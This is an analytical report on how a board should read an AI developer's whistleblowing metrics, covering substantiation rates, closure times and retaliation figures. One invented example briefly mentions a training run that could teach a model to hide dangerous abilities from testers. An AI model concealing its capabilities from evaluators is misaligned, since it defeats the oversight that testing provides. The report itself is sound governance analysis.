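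Staff may also go public because no internal channel could give them what they want. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google who joined public campaigns to influence policy. A compliance officer can't change the law, so these campaigns aren't evidence that a hotline failed. Resignations are more ambiguous. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that a number of AI employees have publicly quit over safety concerns. Some may have exhausted internal routes, while others may have disagreed with the company's strategy.

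Even strong outside evidence can reveal little about a channel, as an Axios news report from November 2026 illustrates. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several felt that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks are. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

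If the sources are right, many people at both companies have seen something that counts as an AI safety concern. A log with no such concerns over the same months would not mean there was nothing to report. But Mills's article doesn't establish whether the sources used an internal channel, whether anyone logged what they said or whether they feared the consequences. It describes open debate about whether to release or even train new models, so many of these concerns may have reached managers without becoming reports. Employees may also see no point in formally reporting a risk that their leaders discuss in public. And two dozen sources, some outside the companies, can't be used to estimate how many employees share these fears or how many stay silent.

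### Choosing between the explanations

No single check is enough, but the staff survey should count most because it is the only one that covers people who saw a problem but didn't report it. The other checks are most useful when their results match the survey's.

| What the checks find | Most likely explanation | What the board should do |
|---|---|---|
| Few staff saw a problem, and auditors, regulators and departing staff raise little that is new | Few problems | Keep the channel visible and repeat the survey each year |
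| Staff saw problems, raised them with managers or in open discussion, and say someone fixed them | Early resolution or open debate | Check a sample of unlogged concerns and log any that someone escalates |
| Staff raised problems, but nobody answered or logged them | Poor recording, or managers who sit on concerns | Require managers to pass concerns on, and audit whether they do |
| Silent witnesses didn't know where to go, and silence is concentrated among new staff, contractors or certain offices | Ignorance of the channel | Train those groups, and expect some reports about old incidents |
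| Silent witnesses say nothing would change, and few anonymous reporters answer investigators' questions | Futility | Tell reporters what the company found and did, and publish examples of what changed |
| Silent witnesses expect to suffer for speaking, reporters hide their names or wait for months, and whole teams are silent under particular managers | Fear | Have someone independent of management review those teams, and offer a route that bypasses their managers |
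| Few staff answer the survey, or the checks contradict each other | Unknown | Bring in outside interviewers, and don't present the low count as good news |

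## Reading the substantiation rate

A board will want to know how often staff reports turn out to be right. The substantiation rate measures this by dividing the number of reports found wholly or partly correct by the number closed with a finding.

The substantiation rate leaves some reports out of its formula, and a report counted as substantiated because it was "partly correct" may have been wrong on the point that mattered most. A rate of 45 per cent therefore does not necessarily mean that 45 of every 100 reports were true, though a director may read it that way.

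### One caseload, five rates

NAVEX calculates the rate in the same way. It excludes reports closed for insufficient information, so they neither raise nor lower the rate.

Suppose a developer receives 30 allegations in a year. Investigators find 6 wholly correct, 4 partly correct and 12 incorrect. They close 5 for insufficient information, and 3 are still open.

| Rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
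| NAVEX's method | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Insufficient information stays in the total | 10 of 27 | 37% |
| All 30 allegations stay in the total | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| Only wholly correct reports count as substantiated | 6 of 22 | 27% |
| Only wholly correct reports count, and insufficient information stays in the total | 6 of 27 | 22% |

The same investigations produce rates that differ by a factor of two.

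NAVEX's exclusion is reasonable, because a lack of information doesn't show that the reporter was wrong. But it also gives a company an easy way to raise its rate. If investigators had closed 6 of the 12 incorrect reports for insufficient information, the rate would be 63 per cent (10 of 16). OpenAI warns staff that it might not be able to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. A board should see how many reports are closed for insufficient information, and whether anyone asked the reporter for more detail first.

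Partly confirmed reports also need checking, because they can count as substantiated. An engineer might allege that a team skipped a required test, that a director ordered the team to skip it, and that the director then hid this from the board. If investigators confirm only the skipped test, the report counts as substantiated even though the two most serious claims remain unconfirmed. Recording a finding for each claim avoids this problem.

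### NAVEX's and ASIC's benchmarks

The median substantiation rate in NAVEX's database was 44 per cent in 2025, down from a record 46 per cent the year before. The middle half of organisations ranged from 28 to 62 per cent, and the middle 80 per cent from 8 to 83 per cent, so very few rates are unusual enough to be alarming by themselves.

Named reports had a median substantiation rate of 50 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for anonymous ones. This gap doesn't show that anonymous reporters are less truthful, because investigators can more easily go back to a named reporter for documents and dates, and most anonymous reports come through the hotline and web form, which have lower rates than other channels. Changes in the anonymous share also have a limited effect on the overall rate. If a developer's reports had exactly these two rates, doubling the anonymous share from 30 to 60 per cent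 would lower its overall rate only from about 45 to 40 per cent.

The subject of the report makes a bigger difference. NAVEX found that 69 per cent of reports about product quality and safety were substantiated, compared with 74 per cent for misuse of company assets and 32 per cent for discrimination. Investigators can often inspect a faulty product or check an expense claim, but in discrimination cases they usually have to establish why a manager did something. These figures pool all reports in the database, so organisations with many reports dominate them and they aren't comparable with the 44 per cent median. They also change considerably over time, and the rate for product quality and safety was only 46 per cent in 2022.

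ASIC reported a much lower figure for Australian companies, an average of 24 per cent. It isn't comparable with NAVEX's median, for several reasons:

- ASIC describes the 24 per cent in one place as a share of the disclosures that companies investigated, and in another as a share of all disclosures within the scope of the whistleblower programme. If a third of those disclosures never reached a finding, 24 per cent of the total would be 36 per cent by NAVEX's method.
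- ASIC defines a substantiated disclosure as one where the company investigated and concluded that the allegations were likely to be true. It doesn't explain how companies should classify a partly correct one.
- ASIC's figure covers disclosures made through designated whistleblower channels, mostly web pages and hotlines, which also have below-average rates in NAVEX's data.
- ASIC gives an average, whereas NAVEX gives a median.

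The figures also differ in scope, but this difference probably has the opposite effect. ASIC's figure covers only disclosures that qualified for legal protection, which should exclude many personal grievances. In NAVEX's data, reports about workplace conduct have a below-average substantiation rate, so excluding them would tend to raise the overall rate.

The two sources differ on how substantiation rates vary with organisation size. In NAVEX's data, the smallest organisations had the highest median rate, at 50 per cent. In ASIC's survey, among companies with at least five disclosures in scope, those with more than 5,000 employees averaged 29 per cent and smaller ones averaged 17 per cent. A developer therefore can't assume that its size explains an unusual rate.

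### Why a high rate may be bad news

NAVEX regards a higher rate as generally a good sign, because it suggests that well-informed staff are making good reports and that investigators are handling them effectively. A higher rate could also mean that people report only when they have proof.

Suppose 100 employees each suspect a different problem, and 40 of them are right. If everyone reports and investigators judge every case correctly, the substantiation rate is 40 per cent. If fear silences everyone except 12 people who have documents, and 11 of those are right, the rate is 92 per cent. The second rate is higher, but 29 real problems went unreported. A board should look at the number of substantiated reports as well as the rate. If the rate rises while that number falls, the board has reason to ask staff what concerns they aren't reporting.

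A low substantiation rate can come from weak reports, which training might help with if staff misunderstand the rules, or from weak investigations. In ASIC's survey, companies that took less than three weeks on average to investigate had an average rate of 15 per cent, compared with 26 to 33 per cent for slower companies. But the faster group contained only four companies, and they may have received claims that were easy to disprove. Rates averaged 39 per cent where the legal team investigated and 26 per cent where HR did. Lawyers may investigate more thoroughly, or they may receive cases with better evidence.

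The substantiation rate also depends on the standard of proof. For example, investigators might close 20 cases and think the allegation is more likely true than not in 9, including 3 in which they are certain. The rate would be 45 per cent if the company only requires an allegation to be more likely true than not, but 15 per cent if it requires certainty.

An outside reviewer can separate these causes by rereading a sample of unsubstantiated cases to check whether the investigators interviewed the people the reporter named, whether they obtained the relevant records and what standard they applied. The reviewer can also compare the substantiation rate for allegations against senior managers with the rate for allegations against everyone else. A much lower rate for senior managers could mean that investigators are reluctant to find against powerful people, though it could also reflect the kinds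 of allegation that senior managers attract.

### Second-hand reports

The evidence suggests that investigators would be wrong to dismiss a reporter who only heard about a problem from someone else. *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (Stubben and Welch, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes an analysis of more than two million reports to over 1,000 US public companies between 2004 and 2017. Managers were 47.7 per cent more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. If they substantiated 30 per cent of first-hand reports, they would substantiate about 44 per cent of second-hand ones.

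A Harvard Business Review article, *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), also covers two million reports from 2004 to 2017, but finds that second-hand reports were nearly twice as likely to be substantiated as firsthand ones. The evidence that second-hand reports are substantiated more often is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the difference.

Stubben and Welch suggested two explanations. Someone with first-hand knowledge may have taken part in the misconduct and be afraid to come forward, so a colleague's account may be the only one the company gets. People are also more likely to report a petty matter when it affects them personally than when it affects a colleague.

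But managers decided which reports to substantiate, and they may have trusted second-hand accounts too much or first-hand ones too little. Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024) investigated this in a series of experiments in *Not just hearsay and rumor*. Managers found first-hand reports less credible because they assumed the employee might be acting out of self-interest, while they believed that people pass on other people's concerns only when they are legitimate. The substantiation rate therefore partly reflects what investigators think of reporters' motives.

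Some evidence suggests that second-hand reports are useful as well as believed. Companies that received more of them had fewer lawsuits and government fines, although better management could explain both, as with report volume generally.

When an AI developer restricts access to its unreleased models, an engineer outside the team may hear that colleagues cut a test short and have no way to check. If the engineer reports it, the developer should investigate. It should also record, for every report, whether the reporter's knowledge was first-hand or second-hand. To test for bias, it could ask a second reviewer to judge a sample of case files that omit how the reporter learned of the problem and whether they stood to gain.

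### Nuclear safety allegations

Nuclear power is one of the few technical, high-hazard industries with public figures on safety allegations. Workers and others can take allegations to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which assesses whether they are correct. The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for that year. Over the previous five years, it substantiated about 22 per cent of concerns about reactors and 47 per cent of those about nuclear materials. The 2024 rates were lower, at 18 and 39 per cent, but some of the materials concerns were still open.

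These figures aren't a benchmark for an internal hotline, because the allegations go to a regulator and many of the people who make them may already have raised them with their employer. Companies, rather than workers, submitted 48 per cent of the 2024 concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking. But the figures show that a competent regulator can reject most reactor concerns and still regard the programme as valuable.

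The substantiation rate also depends on whether the NRC counts concerns or allegations. The percentages above are for concerns, and a single allegation typically contains one to three. NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* instead counts an allegation if the agency substantiated at least one concern in it. If each concern had an independent 22 per cent chance of being substantiated, an allegation containing three would have a 53 per cent chance of being counted as substantiated.

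Individual findings can reveal little about a workplace, as happened at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida. Allegations from people on site rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. Six concerns alleged discrimination, which here means punishing someone for raising a safety issue. NRC staff closed all six as unsubstantiated, though two of the six people had decided not to pursue the matter. But inspectors who interviewed about 75 people in the operations department concluded that senior managers had created an environment in which most operators would not raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command.

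At the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, on-site allegations also rose, from 3 to 11. Inspectors spoke to 179 people there and found the environment adequate. In both cases the NRC responded to the rise in allegations by talking to staff, and relied on what they said.

### Why AI safety concerns don't fit

An investigator can establish whether a team ran a required test much more easily than whether the test was good enough or whether a future model will be dangerous. If an engineer warns that a model has a 10 per cent chance of helping someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and no attack follows, the engineer may still have been right about the odds. If the warning leads to a new safeguard, the warning may be why no attack happened.

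OpenAI doesn't regard its review of these concerns as a formal investigation. It tries to establish whether the right decision-makers are making, or have made, the decision "based on sufficient information". Compliance staff review each concern with subject matter experts. They may conclude that the appropriate people are already involved, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

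A compliance team can sensibly ask whether the decision-makers had the important evidence, since its members are unlikely to be able to settle a technical dispute about a model. But the answer doesn't establish whether the concern was correct. An engineer could be right about the danger even though the decision-makers had all the evidence and accepted the risk, or wrong about the danger but right that nobody had shown the decision-makers an important test result. Recording the first case as "unsubstantiated" and the second as "substantiated" would mislead anyone who took the terms literally.

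OpenAI's steps for misconduct reports include checking for conflicts of interest before assigning a case, but its description of AI safety reviews doesn't include such a check. An expert who worked on a launch could therefore advise on whether a concern about that launch needs to go further. A board could address this by requiring at least one reviewer who had no part in the launch decision.

Some AI safety concerns contain a claim that investigators can check, such as that a team didn't follow the company's safety framework. The developer should investigate that claim and include it in the substantiation rate, and separately track what happens to the rest of the concern.

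### Outcome measures for AI safety concerns

Four measures fit these concerns better. Unless otherwise noted in the table, each is a share of the AI safety concerns closed during the year, with repeated reports of the same problem counted as one concern.

| Measure | What the developer needs to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share that reached the named decision-maker | Who had authority over the decision, and the date that person responded to the concern | Compliance could forward everything in a long digest that nobody reads |
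| Share that changed a test, safeguard or release | What changed, and whether the team had already planned it | Minor edits inflate the figure, and some concerns rightly change nothing |
| Share with written reasons | The decision, the evidence considered and the reply to the reporter's main argument | A standard paragraph could count as reasons |
| Share later borne out by events, among concerns that changed nothing | What would count as being borne out, agreed when the case closes, and the result 12 and 24 months later | Many predictions stay untested, and rare harms may take longer to appear |

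The second measure has a precedent at the NRC, which publishes separate counts of the allegations it receives, those still open and those it substantiates. Another series, *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response*, counts the substantiated allegations that also led the regulator to act. AI developers should also record changes prompted by concerns that nobody can prove correct, because a precaution that takes little money or effort may be worth taking against an uncertain risk.

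Only the first and third of these shares should be 100 per cent. A developer that changed its plans after every concern would let any employee veto a launch, but if it never changed anything, its channel would have no effect.

The last measure covers only concerns that led to no change, because a safeguard adopted in response to a concern can stop the prediction from coming true. Suppose a developer closes 8 AI safety concerns, of which 7 reached the decision-maker, 6 received written reasons and 3 led to a change. Of the 5 that led to no change, 1 comes true within a year, 2 prove mistaken and 2 remain untested. The board should start by finding out whether the concern that came true was the one that never reached the decision-maker, which would be a fault in the channel, or whether the decision-maker considered it and got it wrong, which would be a fault in the company's judgement about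 risk.

An independent board committee, with help from an outside expert, could decide whether a rejected concern later proved correct. The people who rejected it shouldn't make that decision.

### When there are only seven cases

A young developer may close only a few investigations a year. If investigators substantiate 3 reports out of 7, the rate is 43 per cent, almost the same as NAVEX's median. One different finding would make it 29 or 57 per cent.

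To see how much chance matters, treat each case as having the same underlying probability p of being substantiated, independently of the others. The binomial distribution then gives the probability of exactly k substantiated reports out of n:

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

An exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 per cent interval follows the same logic as the Poisson interval for report volume, with p in place of the yearly average. For 3 substantiated reports out of 7, it runs from about 10 to 82 per cent.

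That interval includes NAVEX's median and ASIC's average. It also nearly matches the range covering the middle 80 per cent of NAVEX's clients, which is 8 to 83 per cent. Seven cases therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the developer's underlying rate is high or low.

| Substantiated | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 0% | 0% to 41% |
| 3 of 7 | 43% | 10% to 82% |
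| 10 of 21 | 48% | 26% to 70% |
| 30 of 70 | 43% | 31% to 55% |

A year with no substantiated reports deserves a closer look, but it doesn't prove a whitewash. The chance that none of seven reports is substantiated is under 2 per cent if the underlying rate is 44 per cent, and about 15 per cent if the rate is 24 per cent.

Splitting the cases makes the problem worse. Suppose 4 of the 7 reports were named and 3 were anonymous, and all 3 substantiated reports were named. This isn't strong evidence that investigators don't believe anonymous reporters, because if the 3 substantiated reports were spread at random among the 7, all of them would be named about 11 per cent of the time.

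Combining three years of cases helps, provided the company hasn't changed its counting rule or standard of proof. Even then, 21 cases leave a wide interval around the rate, and clusters of related reports make it wider. A developer with so few cases should give its board "3 of 7" instead of a percentage, along with a short anonymised account of each case. Directors can read seven accounts in an afternoon and judge for themselves whether the investigators did enough.

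## Reading the time to closure

Investigators can reach the right finding too late to help anyone. Boards usually judge speed by the time to closure, counted in calendar days. In ASIC's survey, only 37 per cent of companies used resolution time to measure their whistleblower programme's performance.

### Means, medians and the benchmarks

Suppose a developer closes five cases after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 330 days. The median is 20 days and the mean is 80. The median describes an ordinary case, and the much higher mean shows that at least one case took far longer, so a board should ask for both.

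NAVEX also publishes two figures, which it calculates in the same way as those for reporting delays.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of organisations' medians | 21 days | 28 days |
| Median of organisations' means | 42 days | 42 days |
| Organisations with a median under 10 days | 21% | 11% |
| Organisations with a median of 100 days or more | 12% | 8% |

Ordinary cases took a third longer to close in 2025, but the typical mean did not change. The last two rows show that fewer organisations closed most of their cases very quickly, but fewer were extremely slow. The second change probably kept the mean steady, because the slowest cases affect a mean the most.

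A developer should compare its median with 28 days and its mean with 42. If its median is 35 days, it is slower than the typical organisation, but a manager who compared that median with the 42-day mean could tell the board it was faster. Medians varied widely, with half of organisations between 16 and 51 days and the middle 80 per cent between 9 and 88.

Median closure time also varies with the location and subject of the report. NAVEX's *Case Closure Time increased by 33% year-over-year* (2026) gives 26 days for North America and 51 for both Europe and Asia-Pacific. By subject, the medians range from 16 days for imminent threats to 68 for bribery and corruption. For product quality and safety, NAVEX's closest category to AI safety, the median was 18 days in 2022, 42 in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. It changes too much from year to year to be a useful benchmark for an AI developer.

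ASIC found that Australian companies took an average of 49 days to complete an investigation. This figure is more comparable to NAVEX's 42 days than to its 28, because each company gave ASIC its own average. But ASIC asked about investigations, so some companies may have left out the time between receiving a report and starting to investigate it. Companies that outsourced some investigations averaged 62 days, compared with 40 for those that did not. A developer's average may therefore be longer because it hires outside investigators to avoid conflicts of interest.

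A very short closure time should also prompt questions. NAVEX warns that regulators and auditors will be sceptical if a company closes workplace civility complaints in three days when others take about a month.

### What the developer counts as closed

Companies do not all count a case as closed at the same point. Vandekerckhove (2026), in *Whistleblowing Management Systems and Speak-Up Cultures*, describes closing a case as reaching a finding and making recommendations, after which the organisation's leaders decide how to correct any wrongdoing. Under that definition, a developer could close a case about a missing safeguard months before anyone builds it.

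The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, closes cases much later. If it requires a firm to act on a whistleblower's report, it keeps the case open until the firm has completed every step, according to its *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022* (2023). The FCA acknowledges that this often looks like delay. A developer that used the FCA's rule would have longer closure times than one that closed cases at the finding, even if both fixed problems equally quickly.

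Referrals cause a bigger distortion. A compliance team may pass a report to HR or security and mark it closed the same day, although the other department has only just started work. NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) treats same-day closure as a possible sign of this. Across its six broad categories of report, the number closed within 24 hours ranged from 24.6 to 36.9 per cent of the number received in 2024, and from 15.2 to 24.7 per cent in 2025.

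Some cases closed on the same day are finished, for example because the reporter only had a question. But NAVEX says that such cases often remain under investigation elsewhere, and it recommends keeping a case open until the review and any resulting action are complete. Employees will blame the channel if their report gets lost in another department.

The drop in same-day closures may explain part of the rise in NAVEX's median. If 30 per cent of cases close on the day they arrive and the rest close at an even pace over the next 80 days, the median is about 23 days. If the same-day share falls to 20 per cent, the median rises to 30 days, even though no investigation takes longer. The drop can't explain the whole rise, because same-day closures only fell back to near their 2023 level, when the median was 22 days. NAVEX suggests that growing caseloads, staff cuts and time spent checking the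 output of AI tools may also have slowed investigations.

An auditor can test for this by listing every case closed within a day, then asking the department that received each one when its own work ended.

### The cases still open

The usual calculation covers only closed cases, so the slowest ones don't count until they close. Suppose a developer received ten reports and closed six, after 5, 9, 14, 20, 28 and 40 days. The other four are still open after 60, 85, 110 and 150 days. The median for the closed cases is 17 days, which looks excellent against a benchmark of 28, but four of the ten reporters have already waited at least 60 days.

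An average time to closure based only on closed cases leaves out reports that are still being assessed, and there can be many of them. *The FCA Pledges to Improve Its Whistleblowing Framework*, an article by the law firm Akin Gump, cites figures the regulator released in May 2022. The FCA was still assessing 304 of the 1,075 reports it had received in 2020, or 28 per cent, and 149 of the 1,179 from 2019.

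The Kaplan–Meier method solves this problem. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. Here, an open case is like a patient who is still alive. Nobody knows how long the case will last, but it has lasted at least as long as its current age. The calculation takes four steps:

1. For each case, write down the days it took to close or, if it is still open, its age so far.
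2. Go to each day on which a case closed, and count how many cases were still open just before.
3. Work out what share of those cases stayed open, and multiply it by the running total from the previous step (which starts at 100 per cent).
4. Find the first day on which the running total is 50 per cent or lower. That is the median.

In symbols, if d cases close on a given day out of n that were open just before, the running total is multiplied by 1 − d/n. For the ten cases, this gives:

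| Day | Open just before | Closed that day | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 14 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 28 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 40% |

The median time to closure is 28 days, not 17. The estimate stops at 40 per cent because the last four cases are still open.

In this example a simple count would give the same answer, because every open case has already been open longer than any closed case took to close. The method is needed when some cases are recent. Suppose an eleventh report arrived 10 days ago and is still open. It counts as an open case on days 5 and 9, then drops out of the calculation because nobody can know whether it will still be open on day 14. The share still open on day 28 is now 51 per cent, so the median rises to 40 days.

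One new case should not change anyone's view of the channel that much. With so few reports, the estimated share closed within 30 days is a steadier measure. It was 50 per cent before the eleventh report and 49 per cent after.

The method assumes that recent cases will close at about the same pace as older ones. If a surge of reports has overwhelmed the investigators, the estimate will be too optimistic.

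The developer could also have closed its four slow cases on arrival by referring them to other departments. The same ten reports would then produce a third median:

| Treatment of the four slow cases | Median time to closure |
|---|---|
| Marked closed on the day of referral | 7 days |
| Left out because they are still open | 17 days |
| Included by the Kaplan–Meier method | 28 days |

Leaving out open cases also makes a company look worse when it clears a backlog. If the developer closes the four old cases 40 days later, and six new cases take the same times as last year's six, the median for the ten closed cases is 34 days, twice last year's 17. A board that saw only this figure might criticise the investigators just as they were catching up. The board should therefore see the number and age of open cases next to the median every quarter.

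### The time limits OpenAI sets itself

Readers can also judge a developer's speed against its own promises. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within 2 business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to update the reporter within 30 days of the report. Its 2024 policy left feedback entirely to the company's discretion, according to AIWI. AIWI welcomed the new limits but noted that they fall short of the monthly updates SB 53 requires.

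OpenAI could meet both limits and still take a year to close a case, so the 30 days can't be compared with NAVEX's 28. In the example of ten reports, five were still open on day 30. The developer would have owed those five reporters an update, but the time to closure doesn't show whether they received one. OpenAI's board could instead ask for the share of reports acknowledged within 2 business days and the share of reporters who received an update or a result within 30 days.

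The limits are tighter than the EU's, which allow seven days for acknowledgement and three months for feedback. Vandekerckhove, who led the group that wrote the international standard on whistleblowing systems, warns that the EU's minimum may be "too little too late". A reporter who hears nothing may conclude that the company is ignoring the report, even if it is investigating diligently. He suggests an automatic acknowledgement, a personal message a few days later, and then an update at each stage on the next steps and how long they should take.

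OpenAI's two time limits appear only in the misconduct section of its policy. For AI safety concerns, the company commits to telling anonymous reporters when the review has ended, but it sets no deadline for acknowledging a report, giving an update or reaching a decision.

### Answers that come before the decision

A fixed number of days would not be an adequate benchmark for AI safety concerns anyway, because many of them relate to a decision the company is about to make, such as whether to release a model or start a risky training run. The time left before that decision may be much shorter or longer than the benchmark.

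In the first of two invented cases, an engineer reports on 1 March that a test of a model's hacking ability is too weak. The company releases the model on 13 March, and Compliance closes the case on 21 March. Closure takes 20 days, well under NAVEX's median, but comes eight days after the release. In the second case, also on 1 March, a researcher at another developer warns that a training run planned for 29 June could teach a model to hide dangerous abilities from testers. That developer closes the case on 30 May, after 90 days, which is more than three times NAVEX's median, but the decision-makers still have 30 days to change the run.

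A developer can measure this with the share answered before the decision:

share answered before the decision = concerns answered before the decision took effect ÷ concerns raised before a decision that took effect during the year

Suppose staff raised eight AI safety concerns about decisions that later took effect this year. The developer answered five before the decisions took effect and two afterwards, and has not yet answered the eighth. The share answered in time is 5 out of 8, or 63 per cent. This measure counts the unanswered concern as a failure, whereas an ordinary closure time would leave it out.

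The developer needs some rules for the count:

- **The decision.** At intake, someone records which decision the concern is about and when it is due. If staff will use a model internally before its public release, and the concern applies to that use, the internal date is the one that matters.
- **The answer.** Someone with authority over the decision must respond to the reporter's main argument. An acknowledgement or a promise to look into it doesn't count.
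- **Changed dates.** If the company postpones a release to deal with the concern, the new date applies. If it cancels the release, the concern leaves the calculation and the developer lists it separately.
- **Late concerns.** A concern raised two days before a release stays in the count, because the final test results may have arrived only that week. The developer can show these cases separately.
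- **Other concerns.** Concerns raised after a release, or about no particular decision, need their own time limits.

Managers could raise the share by rejecting every concern within an hour, so the board should also read the written reasons. An answer on the morning of a release may come too late to change anything, so the developer should record how many days were left before the release. A late answer can still be useful if the developer can pause a training run or withdraw a model, but it can't take back model weights that it has published for anyone to download.

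When there are only a few cases a year, the list of misses is more informative than the percentage. For each miss, the board should ask who let the decision go ahead and whether that person knew the concern was still unanswered.

### Whether unanswered reporters go outside

A slow or missing answer may also lead a reporter to take the concern to a regulator or journalist. Most of the evidence comes from people who have already reported externally. The FCA surveyed people who had reported to it and received 21 complete responses. The most common reason for contacting the regulator, chosen by 13, was that their internal complaint had been ignored. The sample is tiny, and it can't show how many people gave up after their complaints were ignored.

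Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, studied 868 cases from a British advice line for whistleblowers. People generally tried two or three times inside the organisation before reporting outside it, if they did so at all, and tended to look for a more independent recipient each time. Callers to an advice line have probably had more trouble than most reporters, but the pattern suggests that a company usually gets another chance to respond, and that a second report about the same problem is a warning that the first response did not resolve it.

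US surveys found a similar order of events. Davis Polk's *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct* describes a 2011 Ethics Resource Center survey in which only one in six employees had ever reported misconduct outside the company. Of those, 84 per cent had first tried the company's own procedures. In later data from the Ethics Resource Center's *The State of Speak Up Cultures Today* (2014), half of those who went outside said one reason was that the problem was continuing and they thought an outsider could stop it. That reason could apply even if the company had replied promptly but changed nothing.

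In a 2023 survey by the law firm Freshfields, employees most often said they would go straight to the authorities if their employer mishandled their first report. But people do not always do what they say they would in surveys, and mishandling includes more than delay.

None of these studies separates a slow answer from a rejection or from no answer at all, so they can't show how many days of waiting lead someone to report externally. There is stronger evidence that people who report externally often feel ignored first. Rothschild and Miethe, whose interviews with more than 200 American whistleblowers Vandekerckhove and Phillips summarise, found instead that managers' attempts to discredit or punish people did most to turn concerned employees into persistent opponents.

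Frequent messages may not help if they contain no news. Of the FCA's respondents, 17 had accepted its offer of progress updates, and most did not find them reassuring. They complained that the updates lacked substance or did not reveal whether the FCA was investigating. A developer could record, for every open case, the number of days since the reporter last learned something new. If the reporter in the 150-day case has heard nothing since the acknowledgement, the board should have someone contact that person now.

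## Reading retaliation complaints

An employee who sees a colleague punished for speaking up has a strong reason to stay quiet. Boards therefore often ask for the number of retaliation complaints, but people easily confuse three different quantities:

- retaliation that happens, whether or not anyone mentions it
- retaliation complaints, which are the claims that the company records
- complaints upheld, which are the claims that investigators find correct

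A company can count how many retaliation complaints it receives and how many it upholds, but it can only estimate how much retaliation happens, which may be many times more than either count.

### What organisations record

In NAVEX's data, retaliation was the main issue in 1.20 per cent of all reports in 2025, up from 0.96 per cent in 2022. The median organisation's share was higher, at 3.23 per cent, partly because the median seems to leave out organisations with no such reports, as with product safety. A company with 40 reports a year would expect about one retaliation complaint every two years at the pooled rate, and slightly more than one a year at the median.

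Both percentages divide retaliation complaints by reports of every kind, so neither measures a reporter's risk of retaliation. An increase in reports about expenses would lower both even if managers treated reporters as before.

ASIC found that about 3 per cent of the disclosures that qualified for legal protection alleged mistreatment of a whistleblower. Only 24 of the 134 companies had such an allegation, but only 75 had received any qualifying disclosures. At 14 per cent of companies, nobody had the job of protecting whistleblowers from harm, so staff there may not have known whom to tell.

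The English National Health Service (NHS) has a similar figure. Its staff can take concerns to Freedom to Speak Up Guardians. The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) lists 37,770 cases in 2025/26, of which 1,104 (2.9 per cent) involved "perceived detriment", or harm that workers believed they had suffered for speaking up. In 2017/18 there were 361 such cases, 5.1 per cent of a much smaller total. The NHS could therefore truthfully report either that the number of detriment cases has tripled or that their share has fallen by more than two-fifths.

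Three sources give figures of about 3 per cent, but these come from case records, which include harm only if someone mentions it. Harm that begins after a case closes may never enter those records. A director therefore can't infer from these figures that roughly 3 per cent of reporters suffer retaliation.

### What reporters say when asked

Surveys of people who report misconduct give far higher figures. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US membership organisation, has surveyed employees about workplace conduct since 1994. Its *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) drew on an online panel of 75,495 employees in 42 countries between August 2022 and January 2023. In the median country, 46 per cent of those who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation. This includes people who experienced it after only some of their reports.

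In the United States, 49 per cent of employees who reported misconduct said they faced retaliation in 2023, down from 66 per cent in 2020, according to ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024). The 2023 survey had 2,845 respondents from for-profit businesses. Of these, 46 per cent had seen misconduct and 64 per cent of those had reported it, so the 49 per cent is based on roughly 840 people. Sampling error would be only 3 or 4 percentage points in either direction.

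Question wording and the choice of respondents can matter much more. ECI has published at least three US figures from its 2020 survey. The 66 per cent figure covers employees of for-profit companies. *Why has Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct Skyrocketed?* gives 79 per cent for US employees, and *Stat of the Week* (2022) gives 82 per cent, counting everyone who experienced retaliation after some or all of their reports.

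The long-term trend is just as uncertain. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put the US retaliation rate at 44 per cent, up from 22 per cent in 2013. An ECI researcher said the later jump to 79 per cent came partly from asking the question differently, and that employees had also become more aware of what counts as retaliation. A developer that surveys its own reporters should therefore ask them the same questions every year.

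ECI defines retaliation as an inappropriate negative action or behaviour against an employee as a result of reporting misconduct. That covers much more than dismissal. The most common forms in the 2023 US survey, few of which would appear in a personnel file, were being ignored by other employees (25 per cent), being ignored by a supervisor (24 per cent), unfavourable assignments (24 per cent), verbal abuse by other employees (23 per cent) and exclusion by a supervisor from decisions or work activity (21 per cent).

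Retaliation rates among people who reported misconduct can look alarming next to rates among all staff. In the accounting firm EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 16 per cent of employees said they had faced retaliation or seen someone suffer for reporting. In ECI's US results, 49 per cent of reporters perceived retaliation, which implies about 14 per cent of all employees (46 per cent × 64 per cent × 49 per cent). The two surveys are therefore closer than 16 and 49 per cent suggest, although EY's question also covers witnesses. EY's figure for board members was four in ten, so many directors may know from experience that retaliation happens.

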